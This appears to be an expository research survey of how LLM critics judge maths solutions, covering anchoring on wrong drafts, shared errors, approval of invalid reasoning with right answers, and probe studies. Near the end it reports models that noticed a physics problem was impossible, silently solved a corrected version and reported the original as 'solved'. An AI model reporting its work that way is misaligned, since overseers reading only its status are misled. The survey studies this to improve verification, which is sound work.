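A critic that checks a solution by solving the problem itself can usually see that solution, and reading it can change the critic's answer. This seems to have happened to GPT-4 on the problem about Francine's driving, which it solved on its own but got wrong after reading a solution with a false assumption. *Anchoring* is a shift in the critic's reasoning or verdict toward the candidate solution, caused by reading it.

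A single case like this proves little, because GPT-4 might have answered differently on a second attempt anyway. There are also two other reasons why a critic might approve a wrong solution. It may share the solver's misconception, in which case it would have made the same mistake without any help. Or it may have a general habit of approval and accept most of what it reads. Suppose that a critic approves the pen solution ending in $2. The three explanations lead us to expect different behaviour elsewhere:

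| Explanation | Critic's answer before reading | Critic's answer after reading | Verdict on a solution ending in $7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | $4 | $2 | Probably accepts |
| Shared misconception | $2 | $2 | Rejects |
| Habit of approval | $4 | $4 | Accepts |

To tell whether a flawed solution swayed the critic or the critic already shared its misconception, researchers can have the critic solve the same problems many times, with and without the candidate solution in view. A shared misconception would lower accuracy equally in both conditions, so it can't explain a drop that appears only when a flawed solution is in view. The test also needs error-free solutions, because a longer prompt might lower accuracy whatever it contains. The critic has to write its own answer in both conditions, because it can't give a verdict on a solution it hasn't seen.

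Not all models tend to approve. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tended to answer "no", whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), some models strongly favoured "yes" and others "no". Models that critique maths solutions differ in the same way, as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and Llama-3-8B did on GSM8K, so researchers need to measure this tendency separately for each critic.

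### Solving with a wrong draft in view

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had eleven reasoning-trained models solve problems first without any drafts, then with one or two wrong drafts in the prompt. In the second condition, they instructed each model to check each draft step by step, stop at the first fatal error, label the draft correct or incorrect, and then write a full solution. The model could reuse sound ideas from a draft or adopt a draft it considered correct.

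The drafts were real failed attempts by the three open-weight models that did best on each task, so they were fairly plausible. Cheng and colleagues used only problems that these three models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This left 60 problems from four high-school mathematics competitions, plus questions on science, general knowledge and code, and a puzzle called the Game of 24. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the four competitions averaged together, weighted by number of problems. Because of the cost, they tested the first three models only on the competitions.

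| Model | Competitions, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | Game of 24, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96 | 94 | 95 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93 | 94 | – | – | – |
| GPT-5 | 86 | 83 | 83 | – | – | – |
| Nemotron-32B | 76 | 61 | 58 | 80 | 57 | 52 |
| Nemotron-7B | 61 | 49 | 47 | 75 | 46 | 35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60 | 47 | 45 | 77 | 57 | 57 |
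| gpt-oss-20b | 51 | 18 | 21 | 78 | 42 | 39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51 | 36 | 37 | 78 | 43 | 25 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 27 | 24 | 76 | 33 | 23 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 17 | 8 | 8 | 41 | 16 | 8 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 10 | 7 | 8 | 35 | 5 | 3 |

Most of the open-weight models lost between 9 and 15 points on the competition problems when they saw one wrong draft, and gpt-oss-20b lost 33. The three strongest models lost only 2 or 3. (Six of the twelve published figures for the two Gemini models are identical to two decimal places, so some may be copying errors.) These losses are probably larger than they would be on ordinary problems, because a draft can do the most harm when a model could easily get the problem either right or wrong.

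The content of the draft clearly matters. When told to check a draft, gpt-oss-20b solved 74% of the competition problems if the draft was correct and 18% if it was wrong, compared with 51% without a draft. The instructions to check the draft also matter, at least for this model. Without them, it solved 40% of the problems when shown a wrong draft, so the instructions account for about two-thirds of the 33-point drop from 51% to 18%. gpt-oss-120b also did 5 points better without the instructions. For the other four models tested this way, the difference was at most 2 points.

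A model that approved most drafts and copied their answers would also do well with correct drafts and badly with wrong ones. The losses in the table therefore combine cases where the model accepted a wrong draft with cases where it rejected the draft but still followed its reasoning.

The Game of 24 gives more direct evidence that models follow a draft's reasoning. The player gets four whole numbers and has to make 24 from them with basic arithmetic, using each number once. For 4, 7, 8 and 8, one solution is (7 − 8/8) × 4. We can draw an expression as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and the operations where the branches join, and count the changes needed to turn one tree into another. If a wrong draft is (8 − 4) × 7 − 8, which makes 20, a new attempt of (8 − 4) × 7 + 8 is one change away from it, while the correct solution is several changes away.

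Cheng and colleagues found that models gave answers closer to the wrong draft when they had read it than when they had not. This remained true when the prompt no longer invited them to reuse sound ideas. A shared misconception can't explain the difference, because the same model solved the same puzzle both times.

Reading other solutions can also help. *Algorithmic Thinking Theory* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on average when given five sampled solutions, some right and some wrong, than when given none. The study tested this model on only two questions, but Cheng and colleagues also found large gains when some of the drafts were correct. A strong critic may benefit from comparing solutions that disagree, which it can't do with a single wrong draft.

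### After the model has called the draft wrong

Cheng and colleagues tested in two ways whether labelling a draft as wrong removes its influence. First, they stated repeatedly in the prompt that the draft was incorrect. Second, they analysed only the original runs in which the model itself had labelled the draft incorrect. The table shows percent accuracy on the competition problems, combined as before.

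| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Draft labelled wrong in the prompt | Runs in which the model rejected the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-32B | 76 | 61 | 71 | 81 |
| Nemotron-7B | 61 | 49 | 55 | 71 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60 | 47 | 33 | 61 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51 | 18 | 20 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 51 | 36 | 43 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | 27 | 33 | 45 |

The warning helped the Nemotron and Qwen models, but they still did worse than with no draft. It barely helped gpt-oss-20b, and gpt-oss-120b did 14 points worse with the warning than without it. It's unclear why.

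In the runs where the model itself rejected the draft, only gpt-oss-20b was still well below its no-draft accuracy. The other models roughly matched or exceeded theirs. This is more encouraging than the paper's overall conclusion that successful checking doesn't remove the effect, but the last column overstates the recovery because it leaves out some of the problems and because a model is more likely to reject a wrong draft in runs where it has already found the right answer. The same selection makes gpt-oss-20b's remaining 20-point loss stronger evidence of anchoring, since the model lost that much even in its better runs.

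The effect also lasted longer on graduate-level science questions. Even after rejecting the draft, both gpt-oss models and both Qwen3 models scored 9 to 20 points lower than they had on the same questions without it. On the Game of 24, answers written after rejecting a draft were generally closer to that draft than answers written without one.

A critic can also reject a wrong solution but accept its answer in the explanation. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an example where a student answered 6 and the right answer was 12. The critic's verdict was "incorrect", but its explanation said that the correct answer was 6 and that the student's logic was consistent with this. Without a run in which the critic solved the problem alone, we can't tell whether the student's solution anchored it or whether it would have answered 6 anyway. In either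 case, scoring only the verdict would miss the error in the explanation.

### Attempts to remove the draft's influence

Cheng and colleagues tried two ways of cleaning up a wrong draft before the model used it. In the first, the model revised the draft and then solved the problem with the revision in view. In the second, it wrote a general plan without seeing the draft, kept only the parts of the draft that fitted the plan, and solved the problem with those parts in view.

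Both methods recovered most of the accuracy lost on the competition problems, and sometimes raised it above the level reached with no draft. gpt-oss-120b reached 67% by revising, and Nemotron-32B reached 82% by filtering. However, the model has to work through the problem two or three times, so some of the gain may come from the additional computation. Filtering was more reliable on the science questions, where Qwen3-32B scored 58% with no draft and 34% with a wrong one. Revising the wrong draft lowered the score to 27%, while filtering it brought the score back to 58%. The plan may help because the model writes it before the draft can influence it.

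Cheng and colleagues also trained gpt-oss-20b to start over after finding an error. They used 80,000 examples, half with correct drafts and half with wrong ones. Examples with a correct draft reused its answer, while those with a wrong draft continued with a solution the model had written without seeing any draft. This training raised accuracy with a wrong draft from 18% to 26%, but lowered accuracy with a correct draft from 74% to 48%, slightly below the original model's accuracy with no draft. Reinforcement learning on final answers raised accuracy with a wrong draft by only about 4 points.

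Removing the earlier attempt from view has a similar drawback. *AhaPro* (2026) tested this on picture puzzles that two recent models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and Qwen 3.8 Max, had answered incorrectly. The models could still see the puzzle and a summary of the evidence, including any that conflicted with their answer. They kept the wrong answer 32 and 39 percentage points less often when their earlier reasoning was hidden, but they found the right answer only slightly more often. They also made more errors on puzzles that they had previously answered correctly.

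### Earlier scores and labels

A critic may also see somebody else's verdict without the reasoning behind it. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers, so this isn't evidence about mathematics. In one condition, the model saw only the task, the text and the marking criteria. In another, the prompt added that the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score. The researchers chose this score at random from values below the pass mark of 4.

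Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw the earlier one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its scores by 0.71 points on average and passed the texts 22 percentage points less often. GPT-4.1 lowered its scores by 0.41 points, while Llama-3.1-8B's scores hardly changed.

However, this may not be anchoring on a number. The score GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing fell by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9, so being told that the text had failed before may have been enough to lower it. But on a summary, higher earlier scores did lead to higher new ones. The models also weren't told that the earlier scores were random, and a person told that a text had already failed might reasonably mark it down too.

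A second experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues used labels that people had checked. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three categories by whether they complied with a campaign's rules. Its accuracy was 76.3% without an earlier label and 68.5% when the prompt showed a wrong one. Some of this drop could have come from other changes to the prompt, but GPT-4.1 switched 17 of the 167 messages it had first sorted correctly to the exact wrong label shown. On another 222 messages, which an older classifier had mislabelled, GPT-4.1 corrected 22% when the prompt left out the old label and 11% when the prompt included it.

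Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard the earlier label removed the loss of accuracy on the 219 messages. The same kind of warning didn't help with the numerical scores, at least on the one summary the researchers tested. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop in those scores from 0.43 to 0.63 points.

False reference solutions can similarly mislead a critic. They made every model tested in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) less accurate at marking structured physics questions.

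### Misconceptions that solver and critic share

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* gives some evidence of shared misconceptions. Lu and colleagues tested whether similarity could explain why strong solvers accept more wrong solutions from their own family of models. They converted solutions by twelve models into vectors representing their meaning and measured how close each solver's vectors were to each critic's. The closer they were, the more wrong solutions the critic accepted. This held for the 24 pairs of different models from the same family and for the 108 pairs from different families, so a shared developer isn't the whole explanation.

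A habit of approval can't easily explain this result, because a critic with that habit would accept wrong solutions from similar and dissimilar solvers alike. The critic might make the same mistakes as solvers similar to it, though similar vectors don't show that it does. It might also be more easily persuaded by solutions written the way it writes its own, which would be a form of anchoring. The experiment can't separate these two explanations, because all of the critics read the solutions before judging them.

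*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives cleaner evidence of shared misconceptions, because it compared models' own answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they tended to choose the same wrong answer. This was more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Some wrong options may be more plausible than others, but even then a critic would tend to approve an error it was likely to make itself.

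Training for reasoning seems to worsen the problem when a model checks its own work. Lu and colleagues compared two generations of Qwen models before and after this training. After training, the models wrongly rejected fewer of their own solutions but wrongly accepted more. One likely reason is that Qwen3 models check their work while solving, so they have often already missed any error that remains. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of their solutions, suggesting such checks. The trained models did become more useful as critics of solutions from other model families.

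A critic may also treat an error differently because it wrote the error itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most models it tested often failed to correct errors in their own output but could correct the same errors when they came from someone else. The errors were identical, so neither a misconception nor the solution's content explains the difference.

Shared misconceptions are hard to find by comparing models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that if two models consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to reveal it. A second model asked to confirm a verdict may therefore repeat the first model's mistake.

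### A ceiling for an independent critic

When a critic accepts only candidates that exactly match the answer it has worked out independently, its own error rate limits how often shared misconceptions can lead to false acceptance. It can accept a wrong answer only by reaching the same wrong answer itself, so on problems where the candidate is wrong, it can't accept more often than it makes errors.

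Let *s* be the share of these problems that the critic solves, and let *m* be how often its answer matches the candidate's when both are wrong. Then:

false acceptance rate = (1 − *s*) × *m* ≤ 1 − *s*

If a critic solves 93% of the problems and accepts a candidate solution only when its answer exactly matches the critic's own, its false acceptance rate can't exceed 7%. The rate reaches 7% only if all the critic's wrong answers match the candidate's. If one in five matches, the rate is 1.4%. A rate above 7% means the critic's verdicts depend on the candidate solution in some other way.

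The critic's 93% solve rate has to be measured on the problems where the candidate solution is wrong, which are often the harder ones. Suppose a critic solves 930 of 1,000 problems and the candidates are wrong on 200. All 70 of the critic's failures could be among those 200. A critic that was not swayed by the candidates could then accept up to 35% of the wrong ones, so a false acceptance rate of 20% would not be evidence that reading them had swayed it.

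Zhou (2026) derives this bound in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* and also reports results for Qwen3-4B, which solved 93% of GSM8K problems. The model accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the answer with the candidate in view, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first.

If a critic's false acceptance rate exceeds the ceiling, shared misconceptions can't be the full explanation, but the excess could come from anchoring or from a habit of approval. A critic that approved everything without solving anything would have a false acceptance rate of 100%. PaLM-2, for example, had a rate of 84% on trivia questions it had itself answered correctly. The ceiling on such questions is zero for an independent critic that answers consistently, but PaLM-2 was probably just approving nearly everything. To show that a critic's reasoning has shifted, researchers still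 need to compare the answers it writes with and without seeing the candidate.

Making the critic answer first deals with both problems. Its answer can't drift toward a candidate it hasn't yet used, and comparing the two answers by exact match leaves no room for a habit of approval. The critic may still share the solver's misconception and commit to the same wrong answer. Gozel (2026) found in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* that, on a programming task the critic got wrong, answering first let through more wrong programs than judging them directly. Like any comparison of final answers, the method also doesn't work for most proofs and misses invalid reasoning that ends in the right answer.

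## When a correct answer hides invalid reasoning

Solving a problem first helps a critic catch wrong answers, but it doesn't prevent *answer confirmation*, which is approving bad reasoning because its answer is right. For example, a critic that has already worked out $4 may approve the pen solution that adds pens to dollars, because that solution also ends in $4. Better solvers are more exposed to this error because they more often reach the same correct answer as the flawed solution.

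Models often reach right answers through bad reasoning. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov et al., 2025), former olympiad contestants and finalists judged over 5,000 model-written proofs. On problems with a final answer, requiring valid reasoning as well as the right answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. *FAPO* (2025) reports flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of correct-answer solutions from a range of models.

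*Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) sorts the reasoning flaws of a small Qwen model trained on final answers into several types. One solution finds x = −5 when x is 5, but still gets the right answer because the problem requires only |x|. Another checks n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that a claim holds for all n. The "miracle steps" of the title are correct expressions that appear suddenly after invalid or disconnected work.

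### Four ways to spoil a solution

For *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (June 2026, later revised), Sun and colleagues built VAIR (Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning), a dataset of 1,001 solutions with right answers but invalid reasoning. They took error-free solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and ProcessBench, made the reasoning in each invalid in one of four ways, and checked the results by hand. The table shows the four changes applied to the pen problem.

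| Flaw | Change | Pen problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missing premises | Remove a fact from the question | The question no longer gives the price, but the solution still uses $4 for three pens |
| Missing reasoning | Delete an essential step | 12 / 3 = 4 groups, so the change is 20 − 16 = $4 |
| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in random order | 20 − 16 = 4, then 12 / 3 = 4, then 4 × 4 = 16 |
| Circular reasoning | Replace the working with empty assertion | The change must be $4, because only $4 balances the payment |

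Gemini 3 Flash wrote the circular solutions in a pompous textbook style. Its instructions included an example that "solves" 3x − 5 = 7 by declaring that x has to be 4 to maintain algebraic harmony.

None of the four changes introduces a false calculation or a wrong method, so VAIR doesn't include the flaw in the original pen solution. Missing premises differ from the other three changes because trying to solve the problem first should expose the flaw. If the problem omits the price, a critic can't work out the change due. A critic that approves such a solution has probably taken the missing fact from the solution itself, which is closer to anchoring than to answer confirmation.

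Two control sets each contain 861 solutions to the same problems. One set is error-free, and the other, also by Gemini 3 Flash, has both flawed reasoning and wrong answers. Critics graded every solution from 0 to 3, with 3 for flawless work, 2 for minor errors, 1 for significant errors in reasoning, and 0 for work that is entirely wrong or invents premises. Sun and colleagues counted a grade as correct if it was 3 for an error-free solution or below 3 for a flawed one.

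All nine reasoning-trained models solved at least 94.7% of the problems. They also did well on the controls, giving full marks to 90.5–96.6% of the error-free solutions and to at most 2.6% of those with wrong answers. Their accuracy on VAIR was much lower and varied widely. OpenAI's o1 marked down 25.2% of the flawed solutions, GPT-5 51.6%, DeepSeek-R1 53.7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5 83.4%. The gap between solving and critiquing is therefore at least 43 percentage points for GPT-5 and at least 11 for Fable 5.

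The right answers may not account for all of this drop, because the solutions with wrong answers contain ordinary mistakes, such as arithmetic slips or misread questions, while those in VAIR contain deletions and rearrangements. Sun and colleagues did rule out one difference by having Gemini write 240 more wrong solutions in the style of the originals. Five models still detected between 89% and nearly 100% of them.

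In a separate experiment in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), ten models wrote deliberately bad explanations and then judged their own work. When the explanation supported a wrong answer, the models recognized both as wrong about 90% of the time, compared with about 79% for recognizing a bad explanation that supported a right answer. GPT-5's rate fell from about 80% with wrong answers to 48% with right ones, no better than guessing, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell only from about 98% to 95%. Nobody checked that the explanations were actually wrong, so a model could have scored lower by failing to write a bad one. Still, both experiments suggest that a right answer makes bad reasoning harder to catch, and that the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

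GPT-5 can judge reasoning well. Its verdicts on the Open Proof Corpus were 90.8% accurate, close to the 90.4% rate at which two human judges agreed with each other. Many of those problems ask for a proof, so GPT-5 had no final answer to check. Dekoninck and colleagues also gave their judges rules on how much a correct proof may omit, so their labels may be closer than VAIR's to what models mark as errors.

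### Is a missing step an error?

Models catch nearly all of the circular solutions but have trouble with shuffled and missing steps. Sun and colleagues give these detection rates, in percent, for three open-weight models:

| Flaw | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 93.7 | 88.3 | 100 |
| Missing premises | 68.2 | 63.0 | 73.2 |
| Missing reasoning | 41.1 | 13.7 | 37.5 |
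| Shuffled reasoning | 22.8 | 17.2 | 50.0 |

If these rates held across the whole dataset, gpt-oss-20b would detect about 81% of solutions with circular reasoning or missing premises, but only 31% of those with shuffled or deleted steps. Much of its overall failure therefore counts as failure only if shuffling or deleting a step really makes a solution wrong. Singh and colleagues used the same two alterations in the experiment that made o1 look like a weak critic, and they acknowledged that neither introduces an explicit reasoning error.

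In one VAIR problem, Henry takes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The task is to find how far he rode between the stops. The solution gives 60 − 20 = 40 miles remaining after the first stop and then 25 miles between the stops, omitting the step 40 − 15. DeepSeek-R1 identified the omission, concluded that the student must have done the subtraction without writing it down, and gave full marks, as many teachers would.

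In *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs*, Andersen (2020) interviewed mathematicians about refereeing and found that they also often leave gaps in proofs on purpose, though referees limit some kinds. Under the checking policy in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), critics should ignore routine algebra that a competent reader can fill in, and flag a gap only if the rest of the proof depends on it and standard methods can't fill it. Under that policy, R1 was right about Henry's trip, but a critic should still reject every circular solution.

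VAIR's marking scheme is stricter, but it is less clear about some flaws than others. It lists "logical leaps" among the significant errors, yet none of its six worked examples loses marks for a missing step. People given the same instructions were close to chance on missing reasoning. So were the ten models in Mancoridis and Hitzig's experiment, which recognized only 46% of the explanations they had been told to leave incomplete. Because people and models both performed near chance, the missing-step items are weak evidence that models can't judge reasoning.

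The case against the models is stronger for shuffled steps, because one of the six examples is a shuffled solution with a grade of 1. GPT-5.4 had this example in its prompt when it graded a solution about Jake, who watches a 52-hour show over five days. The solution begins by adding 22 and 11 hours and only later explains where those numbers come from. GPT-5.4 described the order as scrambled but found no real flaw and gave the solution a 3. It clearly failed to apply the marking scheme, but it is less clear whether it also misjudged the reasoning, since every equation is true and a reader can easily put them in order.

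The failure would remain even without the missing-step items. By the same estimate, leaving them out would raise gpt-oss-20b's accuracy only from 57% to 61%. The failure also persisted when Sun and colleagues stated the standard more firmly. They gave four open-weight models a short prompt with the rule that any gap or leap makes a solution incorrect, even if its answer is right, and all four still did much worse on VAIR than on solving.

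Formal logic leaves less room for disagreement. One step in a solution from *LogicGraph* (2026) infers that something is controlled because it is operational and has dispensers, but does not cite the rule that connects those facts to the conclusion. A program that checks whether each step follows from what it cites rejected this one. The model critics accepted it, apparently because they supplied the missing rule themselves.

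Critics may also overlook gaps that invalidate a proof. Ma and colleagues examined the larger errors of their o3-based proof grader and found that it sometimes treated a false general claim as a missing justification and gave partial credit, even though the proof's whole method depended on the claim.

### The human comparison

Sun and colleagues recruited 195 American adults online, all with at least a secondary-school education, and gave them the same tasks. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions, three from VAIR and three from each control set. No one saw the same problem twice. Participants could use calculators but not AI, and earned a small bonus for each correct response.

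Human participants solved 80.8% of the problems and correctly graded 83.1% of the error-free solutions, 80.3% of those with wrong answers and 74.5% of those from VAIR. Their solving–critique gap on VAIR was only about 6 points. They also spent less time grading than solving, whereas the models wrote more text when grading VAIR solutions than when solving the problems.

However, the human participants saw only grade-school problems from GSM8K, while just over half of VAIR comes from the harder MATH problems or from ProcessBench solutions to them. The models graded the MATH items less accurately, so they would score higher on the grade-school items alone. To match the participants, GPT-5 would have to score 23 points higher on those items than it did on all of VAIR. The participants were also paid adults doing familiar arithmetic, and students learning new mathematics might perform differently.

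The figure of 74.5% also means little by itself. Someone who picked one of the four grades at random would mark down 75% of all flawed solutions. The participants weren't grading at random, because they marked down only 16.9% of error-free solutions, but every model marked down less than 10%. Averaging accuracy on VAIR and on error-free solutions gives 79% for people and between 71% and 74% for GPT-5. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets at least 84% and Claude Fable 5 at least 87%, even with the harder problems included. So the best models in the study were better than these participants at telling good reasoning from bad.

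The evidence does show that a correct answer affects GPT-5's ability to catch flaws more than it affects people's. People caught flaws 6 percentage points less often when the answer was correct, while GPT-5's rate dropped by at least 45 points. The difficulty of the mathematics probably doesn't explain GPT-5's drop, because it caught nearly all the flawed solutions to the same problems when the answers were wrong. Differences in the kinds of flaws could explain part of the drop, but people faced those differences too.

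### Solving first, then excusing

To see how critics reach their verdicts, Sun and colleagues had another model classify the critics' chains of thought by method and by outcome. A critic either solved the problem independently and compared answers, or traced the solution step by step. It then missed the flaw completely ("blind endorsement"), noticed something odd but invented an excuse for it ("forced rationalization"), or rejected the solution. On a large share of VAIR solutions, critics solved the problem themselves, and many then missed the flaw or excused it. Critics did not make these excuses when the solution's answer was wrong.

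This looks like answer confirmation, but the classification is rough. A person labelled 100 of the same texts and agreed with the labelling model on 73 of the methods and 75 of the responses to the flaw. For the methods, chance would give about 51 agreements. The model labelled 47 texts as independent solving, compared with the person's 38. For closed models, the labelling model had only summaries of the chains of thought.

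Another problem is that the link between solving first and missing flaws is partly built into the labels. The instructions to the classifying model define independent solving as working out the answer, matching it with the student's and then glossing over the student's steps. A critic that solved the problem first and then checked every step carefully wouldn't fit this definition. The labels for how a critic responds to the flaw can also be wrong. GPT-5.4's verdict on Jake is labeled blind endorsement, although GPT-5.4 remarked on the scrambled order and excused it.

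### What the probes detect

Next, Sun and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of open-weight models at the last word of the solution, before the critic had written anything. The training data were cases the critic later judged correctly: error-free solutions that it accepted and VAIR solutions that it rejected. For gpt-oss-20b, the best probe was about 89% accurate on new cases of these two kinds, but less than 50% accurate on VAIR solutions that the critic wrongly accepted. They conclude that a valid answer can corrupt the model's representation of invalid reasoning.

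A simpler explanation for the below-chance score is that the probe partly predicts the critic's verdict. The verdict always matches the truth in the training cases, so a probe can't learn to tell them apart. A probe that perfectly predicted the verdict, and contained no information about the reasoning, would score 100% on the training groups and 0% on the invalid solutions that the critic accepted.

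The groups also contain different flaws. Based on the detection rates in the table, about 42% of the VAIR solutions that gpt-oss-20b rejected would be circular, but only 4% of those it accepted. A probe could do well in training by recognizing pompous, empty prose, but that would not help it with a shuffled solution.

Sun and colleagues also trained a probe on all three groups, and its accuracy on the solutions that fooled gpt-oss-20b was still near chance. They concluded that a linear probe cannot separate those solutions from valid reasoning. But this conclusion doesn't fit their own breakdown by flaw. A probe trained on all three groups identified 84% of shuffled solutions as invalid, while gpt-oss-20b rejected only 23%. Even if the probe identified every shuffled solution that the model rejected, it must also have identified at least 79% of those that fooled the model.

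Both results can be true if the probe did very badly on the other flaws. In that case, the hidden states contain information that a solution is shuffled, but the model doesn't use it. For missing premises, the probe did no better than the model's verdicts, which suggests the model hadn't detected the flaw. However, the probe may only be recognizing an unusual order of steps, and the breakdown doesn't give its rate of false alarms on error-free solutions.

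A third set of probes followed the models through their chains of thought. For solutions that fooled gpt-oss-20b, the estimated probability that the model represented them as valid started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. Sun and colleagues interpret this rise as the valid answer gradually overriding the reasoning. But these probes had the same training groups, so the rise could also reflect the model settling on a verdict.

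### Changing the answer inside the model

Sun and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the answer causes the verdict. They took VAIR solutions that a model had approved and made copies with the same steps but a final answer that was one too high. They recorded the hidden states at the changed answer and inserted them into a run on the original solution, then let the model write its critique.

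Replacing the states in every layer changed the verdict to "incorrect" for 80.5% of the solutions in Qwen3-0.6B, 52.2% in Qwen3-4B and 55.6% in gpt-oss-20b. Replacing them only in the layer where the probe worked best changed 47.2%, 27.6% and 14.2%. The rates were similar for all four flaws. This is good evidence that the models' verdicts depend on the final answer.

The rise in strict rejections after patching isn't evidence that the right answer had kept the models from detecting the flaw. A solution whose answer is one too high is incorrect, and any sound critic would reject it. In one example, the student's solution simplifies an expression by empty appeals to principle. gpt-oss-20b approved it before patching and rejected it afterwards, on the grounds that the student had written 22a⁵ instead of 21a⁵. It still found no fault with the reasoning. Sun and colleagues class this as a strict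 rejection, so the rise doesn't mean that the models started to check steps properly.

A better test would remove the answer without putting a wrong one in its place. If the model then rejected the empty argument, we could conclude that it had accepted the argument before because the answer was right. Surprisingly, the two larger models still accepted nearly half of the solutions after patching had apparently made the answers wrong, so they can't have been only comparing answers. In a problem about fundraising, gpt-oss-20b's critique described the explanation as unclear but marked the altered answer correct.

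### Does training on answers cause it?

Sun and colleagues blame training that rewards only correct final answers, though they did not test this. According to *FAPO*, flawed solutions with right answers earn the same reward as sound ones, and they become less common as training goes on but never disappear. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning is enough to establish its answer, and found that this kind of training doesn't improve this in general and made it worse on 17 tasks. However, both papers study the reasoning that models write, and a model that writes sloppy solutions could still judge other people's strictly.

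*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) comes closest to testing what happens inside a model. Bangera and Gupta followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on final answers. At each stage, they planted arithmetic errors in its solutions to GSM8K problems and trained probes to detect them. The AUROC for one type of error stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout, and the AUROCs for two other types were equally stable. If training on final answers made models unable to detect errors, we would expect these scores to fall.

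This is only weak evidence against the explanation. The training raised the model's accuracy only from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the first stage tested came after training had begun. The model also never had to critique anything. It might have kept all its information about errors while learning to ignore it.

Critics trained to judge steps also miss many of the flaws in VAIR. Sun and colleagues tested three process reward models and one other judging model, which detected between 42% and 68% of the flaws. The best of them, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, detected 94% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers. An emphasis on final answers could still enter the training of such critics indirectly, because developers often label the training steps by having a model continue from each one and counting how often it reaches the right answer. A strong model can continue correctly past a gap or a jumbled step,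 so the step gets a good label.

A direct test would compare one model before and after training on final answers, giving both versions VAIR and the error-free solutions. Comparing the nine models can't replace this test, because they differ in much more than their training on answers. All nine are reasoning-trained, yet their accuracy ranges from 25% to 83%, so the severity of the failure varies even among reasoning-trained models.

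### Flaws that models state but do not report

DeepSeek-R1 mentioned Henry's missing subtraction and GPT-5.4 mentioned Jake's scrambled steps, but both gave full marks. A score based on grades can't distinguish these cases from ones in which the critic noticed nothing. *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, October 2026) separated the two cases. It gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other had a changed value or assumption that made it physically impossible. The models had to solve each problem and report its status as "solved" or "cannot solve". The prompt didn't warn them that a problem might be flawed.

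One pair is about a beam resting on a bed that can push up on it but can't pull it down. The loads make the left end of the beam rise by 3.49 mm. In the impossible version, a gauge shows that this end moved down by 2.84 mm. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the model of the bed. It then set the reading aside, calculated the answer for a rising beam and reported the problem as "solved".

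This was typical of three recent models, Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5. Together they failed to reject an impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies. They stated the flaw in all 12, but in 11 they answered a corrected version of the problem and reported the original as solved. An engineer reading the replies would see the warning, but a program reading only the status would miss it. In five of the 11, the correction appeared only in the prose and not in the structured answer.

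The models were solving these problems, not critiquing someone else's solutions. Also, 8 of the 12 replies concern the beam and the gauge, where it is natural to ignore one odd reading. AI raters decided whether each reply had stated the flaw, and no human checked their decisions, although separate calculations confirmed which problem each reply had answered. Older models failed in other ways. Sonnet 5 often made the calculation that should have exposed the flaw but drew the wrong conclusion from it.

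Yang and Wang later retested four Claude models with a new response form, which replaced the status "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 rejected all 30 impossible problems, up from 12 on the original form, and Opus 4.8 went from 9 to 30. But Opus 5 had rejected between 23 and 29 in earlier runs on the original form, so its true gain is uncertain. The models also solved fewer valid problems on the new form, with Opus 4.8 falling from 24 to 19 and Sonnet 5.5 from 29 to 25.

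## How small models compute a sum and how they check one

A critic that must give its verdict in one word can't write out any working, so all its checking happens in its hidden states. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traced this checking in four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, using additions that all four could do perfectly. The models mostly checked whether the numbers in a solution agreed with each other, not whether the sum was right.

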